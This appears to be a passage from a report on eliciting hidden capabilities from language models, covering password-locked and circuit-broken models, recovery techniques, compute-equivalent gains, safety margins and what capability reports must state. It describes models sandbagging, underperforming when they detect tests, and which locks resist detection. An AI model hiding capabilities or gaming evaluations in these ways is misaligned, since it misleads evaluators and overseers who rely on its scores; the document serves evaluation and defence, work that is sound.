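Adding small random numbers (noise) to a model's weights might disrupt whatever hides a capability before it damages the capability itself. This seems to work better when an instruction causes the underperformance than when training does. Noise roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's MMLU score when the prompt told it to underperform, but recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance in Le and colleagues' eleven password-locked models. In the auditing game's follow-up tests, noise sometimes improved Cedar and Oak, but it also tended to improve them on tasks where they had no hidden capability.

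Le and colleagues had more success with a targeted edit. They compared the model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it underperformed, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to its honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance without changing any weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. But an auditor needs honest examples from a model that may never behave honestly. When the researchers tried to work without the password on a test of hazardous knowledge, recovery fell to about 28%.

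#### Harder locks

No technique that Le and colleagues tried on their circuit-broken model, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance. The password restored almost all of it, so the model still had the skill. Fine-tuning worked much better on the circuit-broken base model in the table above, so locks of the same general kind can differ greatly in strength.

Tan and colleagues built 48 locked models from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of lock. Editing a single layer restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs across three kinds of lock, but failed at every layer on the fourth, circuit-breaking. A technique's success on one kind of lock is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

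The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. On a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, Le and colleagues' edit appeared to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### Results by technique

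| Technique | What it needs | What it recovered | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot and other prompts | Access to the prompt | Over 50% accuracy on two plain-locked Mistral models | Misled auditors about Cedar and the harmless models; lowered one Mistral model's score |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the task | Ability to train the model; from one demonstration to several hundred | Most hidden performance on long tasks for Greenblatt and colleagues; all of it in the auditing game | Multiple-choice questions with only four demonstrations; some circuit-broken models |
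| Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations | Ability to train; answers from a weaker model | More than the demonstrator's own accuracy | Stayed below the ceiling with any number of demonstrations |
| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Ability to train; good demonstrations of a related task | Nearly everything across the parts of MATH; much of Cedar's hidden ability | Oak, which hid its ability on one task |
| RL fine-tuning | Ability to train; a grader; some successful attempts | Most hidden performance on code and on explaining faulty programs | MATH from a very weak start; some of the models that Jang and colleagues built |
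| Training against refusals | Ability to train; requests the model would refuse | No improvement in the hiding models | Both hiding models in the auditing game |
| Random noise in the weights | Access to the weights; many test runs | About double the MMLU score of Qwen3-32B when told to underperform | At most 3% recovery on eleven password-locked models |
| Edits to internal activity | Access to the model's internals; examples of honest answers | 94–101% on the models that Le and colleagues locked with passwords | Circuit-broken models; cases without honest examples |

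### Limits of artificially hidden capabilities

A lock that researchers add at the end of training may be easier to remove than underperformance that develops in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models of only 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to short lists of numbers. They locked some models after the task had been learned and trained others with the lock from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though still only a small number of demonstrations. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for large models.

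Another result suggests that some locks were shallow. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak answers the models were already imitating. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though those answers were no better than the models' own. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

The researchers had also trained the strong models specifically on each task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill picked up in pretraining and never practised. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about innocent underperformance than about deliberate sandbagging. RL may have had an unrealistic advantage too, because the weak answers were genuine attempts at the task and sometimes succeeded.

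The password-locked models probably did not understand that they were sandbagging, according to Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. A model that did understand might adapt to the tester's methods, making its capabilities harder to elicit. But it might also have to reason about when to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues note that a tester could catch it by reading that reasoning.

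The password score is not always a true ceiling, because a little training can take a model past it. Oak gained about 35 points on Intercode CTF from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, a recovery of about 270%. Researchers can hide only a capability they already know how to bring out, so these experiments can't show whether a technique would find a skill that nobody has yet seen in a model.

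Most of the tests also used small models and tasks with clear right answers. The locked models in the 2024 study had at most 7 billion parameters. Cedar and Oak had 70 billion, but both came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues studied ten models, counting the trial game, and used one blue team. That sample is too small to estimate how often one demonstration would fail.

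## Choosing techniques and interpreting a low score

A tester with an ordinary model has no password and doesn't know the model's best possible performance, so they have to choose a technique based on what they can find out beforehand. Four facts matter most: whether the tester can train the model, whether good demonstrations of the task exist, whether a grader can reliably recognise success, and whether the model ever succeeds without training.

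### A decision procedure

The tester should first read some transcripts and repair ordinary faults, such as truncated replies, refusals and a scorer that rejects correct answers. The table then gives a starting point. A dash means the fact does not change the choice.

| Can train the model | Good demonstrations | Reliable grader | Ever succeeds | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Yes | – | Prompt search, a large token budget, then many samples |
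| No | – | No | – | Several prompts, a large token budget, then a majority vote if answers can match |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | I.i.d. fine-tuning, then RL |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | I.i.d. fine-tuning |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | RL |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Easier versions of the task or weak demonstrations, then RL |
| Yes | No | No | – | Weak demonstrations, with experts grading a small sample by hand |

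Finding flaws in software usually belongs in the third row, because experts have published many worked examples and a program can check whether an exploit runs. Planning a long laboratory procedure often belongs in the last row, where a low score is least informative. Partial access to a model can also limit the choice of techniques. When METR worked on GPT-4 agents, OpenAI's interface offered only supervised fine-tuning, so METR could not use RL on the model's weights, however good the grader was.

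*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends allowing many attempts when the threat model makes them relevant, as with code. For other tasks, it also accepts weaker methods such as best-of-N or voting.

The tester should sample the model many times before any fine-tuning, because the number of successes shows whether RL will have anything to reward. That count will also be the best evidence of whether training revealed the skill or added it. Supervised fine-tuning comes next if there are demonstrations, followed by RL. The tester should then choose the prompt and token budget again, since the trained model may do best with different ones.

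Repeated sampling belongs at the end because earlier training makes it much more effective. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Ten samples give it a 1% chance of at least one success. If training raises its success rate to 5%, ten samples give it a 40% chance. Without that training, the model would need about 510 samples to reach the same chance.

Some combinations work badly, such as answer-only demonstrations with a reasoning model. A tester who can train the model should try fine-tuning as well as prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, another study of password-locked models, fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompts and pre-written openings to the reply did fairly well, and steering the model's internal activity was ineffective.

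### Comparing gains and costs on one scale

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into training compute. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score with the technique. Then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

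$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

The researchers took their figures from published results rather than their own experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those questions was more than 20. The table gives some of their other estimates.

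| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), less elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
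| An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, while training with five times the compute would have cost another $200 million. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a model than to train one.

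The last row of the table shows how much a gain depends on the benchmark. A technique can improve one test score as much as a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would and not improve another at all, whereas extra pretraining tends to help on most tasks. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they leave open how far the gains add up when a tester combines techniques. Two techniques equivalent to 5 and 10 times the compute may be equivalent to less than 50 times together, because they may correct the same mistakes.

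Epoch AI's later *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimates a gain of about 9x on GPQA-Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates run from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Training and longer thinking seem to contribute about equally, which would make each worth a little over 3x, since the factors multiply. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement.

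Epoch AI had to guess which models formed a pair, and it ignored other improvements made between them, so these figures are rough. They can still help a tester decide where to focus. Switching off a model's reasoning may lower its performance as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of ten.

### From "it scored low" to "it cannot do this"

Suppose a team tries hard to bring out a dangerous skill and the model still scores low. To conclude that nobody will get the model to do the task, the team needs all of these premises:

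1. The failures belong to the model and do not come from a bug, a refusal, a strict scorer or a small token limit.
2. The team ran enough questions and attempts to rule out bad luck.
3. The test tasks are no harder than the dangerous task, or are steps that the dangerous task cannot do without.
4. The techniques would have brought out the skill if the model had it.
5. The model was not resisting in a way that the techniques leave intact.
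6. Nobody who gets the model can do better than the team did, now or during the period that the claim covers.

Testers can largely settle whether faulty scoring or bad luck caused a low score by reading transcripts and running more attempts. It is harder to establish that the test matches the danger, because testers have to use a substitute for a real attack. If the model fails at a step that every version of the attack requires, it would fail at the real attack too, but if it fails an exam that also demands a lot of irrelevant knowledge, it might still manage the attack.

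Whether the techniques would have worked is the central question, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill, and let $r$ be the probability that the team's methods would reveal it. If a model without the skill always scores low, then the probability that a low-scoring model has the skill anyway is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}.$$

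With $\pi = 30\%$ and $r = 90\%$, this is about 4%. With $r = 50\%$, it is about 18%, so a mediocre effort leaves more than half of the original suspicion in place. Nobody can measure $r$ directly for an ordinary model. METR suggests trying the procedure on a reference model whose abilities are familiar, and possibly on a password-locked one, although an artificial lock may make $r$ look higher than it is.

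A team that is 95% sure of each of the six premises can be only about 74% sure that all six are true, if the premises are independent. If any premise is false, the low score no longer supports the conclusion that the model lacks the skill, but it doesn't show that the model has the skill either.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

A low score can support a claim about what people could get a model to do or about what the model might do by itself. Safety researchers call elicitation for the first kind of claim human-bounding and elicitation for the second generalisation-bounding. Both use prompts, tools and fine-tuning, but they need different evidence.

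In human-bounding elicitation, a red team of testers stands in for the attackers. The red team mainly needs at least as much skill, labour and access as the attackers have. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist. They do not outmatch every researcher in the world, but they can read the same published methods as the terrorist and repeat their tests as those methods improve. If the model fails for a stronger red team with the same access, it will probably fail for weaker attackers too, even if nobody knows why it failed.

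That reasoning does not hold for generalisation-bounding elicitation, where the concern is that something in real use will prompt the model to do what it would not do in a test. A model that sandbags whenever it detects signs of a test could underperform even with a very skilled red team and still use the capability in deployment. The developer therefore has to argue either that the model is not sandbagging or that training would have removed the sandbagging.

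Several observations can support the claim that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out a sandbagging strategy when asked for one, its scores follow the trend set by smaller models, and it fails hard questions but not easy ones. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks risks producing an odd pattern of scores, and training is more likely to remove the behavior if the model does it on many. But this evidence is weak for skills with no expected level. For example, nobody knows how good a given model should be at deceiving a tool that reads its internal activity, so a falsely low score on that task would not look strange.

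Training can also miss some abilities. For example, a model might be able to learn a job over a month because habits it acquired in much shorter tasks happen to carry over. Developers may have no practical way to train on month-long episodes, so if the model withheld this ability, they could not use training to bring it out.

### Which kind of test to trust

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* ranks tests by how hard they are for a model to game, with i.i.d. fine-tuning the hardest, then RL fine-tuning, then tests without fine-tuning. He thinks regulators probably should not write this last kind into law, because he expects it to become unreliable as models advance.

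The ranking is less convincing when people would not demonstrate the best method. For example, a search algorithm called Canonical ES found a bug in the video game Qbert that gives enormous scores. A model fine-tuned on expert play might never master all the skills it needs to score three million points without the bug, while RL might find the bug and reach that score without those skills. I.i.d. fine-tuning would then underestimate the score the model can reach.

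The same thing can happen in useful work. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent on the experts' demonstrations would teach it to check less often, which might make it worse at the tasks.

I.i.d. fine-tuning tests whether a model can do the task as people do it, and RL tests whether it can find any way of doing it. An employer may care about the first, since an exploit in one game is little evidence of skill at other work. For a safety claim, whether the model can do the task usually matters more than how it does it. Hubinger's order is therefore a good guide to how well each technique resists deliberate underperformance, but not to which will give the highest score. Testers should run both if they can, and treat a low score from i.i.d. fine-tuning alone as weak evidence of inability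 on tasks where models and people work differently.

### What evaluators and developers do

AISI gives its researchers a checklist for elicitation experiments that covers choosing a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of training. Researchers record techniques that failed as well as those that worked. AISI also relates elicitation effort to particular attackers. They differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a skilled state team and an amateur using a chat window can get very different results from the same model.

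METR's guidelines are more specific about when to stop. Before running the test set, the tester works through failures on practice tasks until every spurious one has a fix. The tester must also address all the major causes of the remaining failures, or the five most important causes if new kinds of failure keep appearing. Every recorded failure needs an explanation, so an outsider can check the work from the transcripts.

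METR also lists warning signs. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much higher score on practice tasks than on test tasks suggests overfitting. If excluding or repeating some runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

METR hopes an experienced small team could do all this within a month, but testers do not always get that long. METR had about ten days for its early tests of o1 and could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the agent's software were still bringing large improvements, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

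Government institutes have begun to agree on common practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.

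The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. A tester with 100 questions might keep 25 for the final score. If the model tried each of those once and got them all wrong, its true average success rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

NAAIMES calls for the same grading rules for every model but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The guide doesn't cover agents or the interpretation of results, so it helps a tester obtain a sound score but not decide what a low one proves. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results hold in real conditions, so a low score caused by an unsuitable prompt would lack it if users could easily find a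 better one.

Companies' safety frameworks say how they will handle severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. Another was whether the company accounted for improvements after training. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

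Commitments to outside checking were weaker still, with no company scoring above 25% on letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods. None committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, though a company may do more or less than it promised. But unless a company publishes the details of each test, outsiders who want to rely on a model's low score have little else to hold the company to.

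### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's measured ability and the level that would be dangerous, to account for better techniques later. Davidson and colleagues call it a safety buffer and suggest that protective measures begin before a model reaches the dangerous level.

METR ran preliminary experiments on the size of such a margin, testing agents built on several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing servers, writing programs and answering research questions. With a simple agent program, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks, while OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a reward model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the last gain was not statistically significant.

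A team that had tested only the base model would have needed a margin of 33 points to cover later gains, compared with 8 points for a team that began with OpenAI's trained version. So a developer can shrink the margin by doing more elicitation before the test.

The 8 points are not a general guide, because METR used only some of the available techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. AISI's later cybersecurity tests showed that a bigger token budget alone can bring large gains. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably made the first gap look too large.

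Better AI models can also improve the performance of older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and those written by stronger models raised its accuracy much more than those it wrote for itself. A model that looks safe at release could therefore become more capable when stronger models arrive, without any change to its weights. The strongest scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark and handed parts of the reasoning to ordinary programs, so some of the improvement came from the scaffold itself and might not carry over to other tasks.

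A developer can use compute-equivalent gains to set a rough margin. Suppose that scores on a dangerous task rise by 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a model scores 40%. If the developer expects later techniques to be worth ten times the compute, it should plan for a score of 52%, or 64% if it expects them to be worth a hundred times. Testing smaller models on the same task would show how fast scores rise with compute, though a skill that appears suddenly would not follow this trend.

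The margin also has to stay large enough until the next test. A company that hosts its own model can retest it and restrict it if necessary. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft committed to retesting at least every six months, partly to check for better fine-tuning and tools. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so its margin has to cover everything people might learn to do with the model for as long as the model's abilities matter.

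### What a capability report must state

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record most of the settings below, and METR adds the explanation of failures and the declarations about untried improvements and the safety margin. A reader can interpret a low score only if the report states:

- the claim that the score is meant to support, including whose use of the model it covers and for how long
- the exact version of the model, the service that hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on
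- the source and number of the test questions, how they relate to the real danger, and how the tester separated them from the practice questions
- the final prompt and tools, and what the tester tried and rejected
- the temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, with the share of replies that reached the limit
- the number of attempts per question, and whether the score is an average, a vote or the best of several
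- for supervised fine-tuning, the number and quality of the demonstrations and the scores at different amounts of training
- for RL, the number of attempts, the success rate at the start and the grader
- how the tester checked the grader against human judgement
- the scores before and after elicitation, with their margins of error
- why the model failed, according to the transcripts, and any signs of refusal, cheating or awareness of the test
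- how much the same procedure recovered from a model with a known hidden skill
- any easy improvement that the tester knows of but did not try
- the size of the safety margin, the evidence for it and the date of the next test
- who ran the test, how long they had access, and whether the developer could change or block the findings
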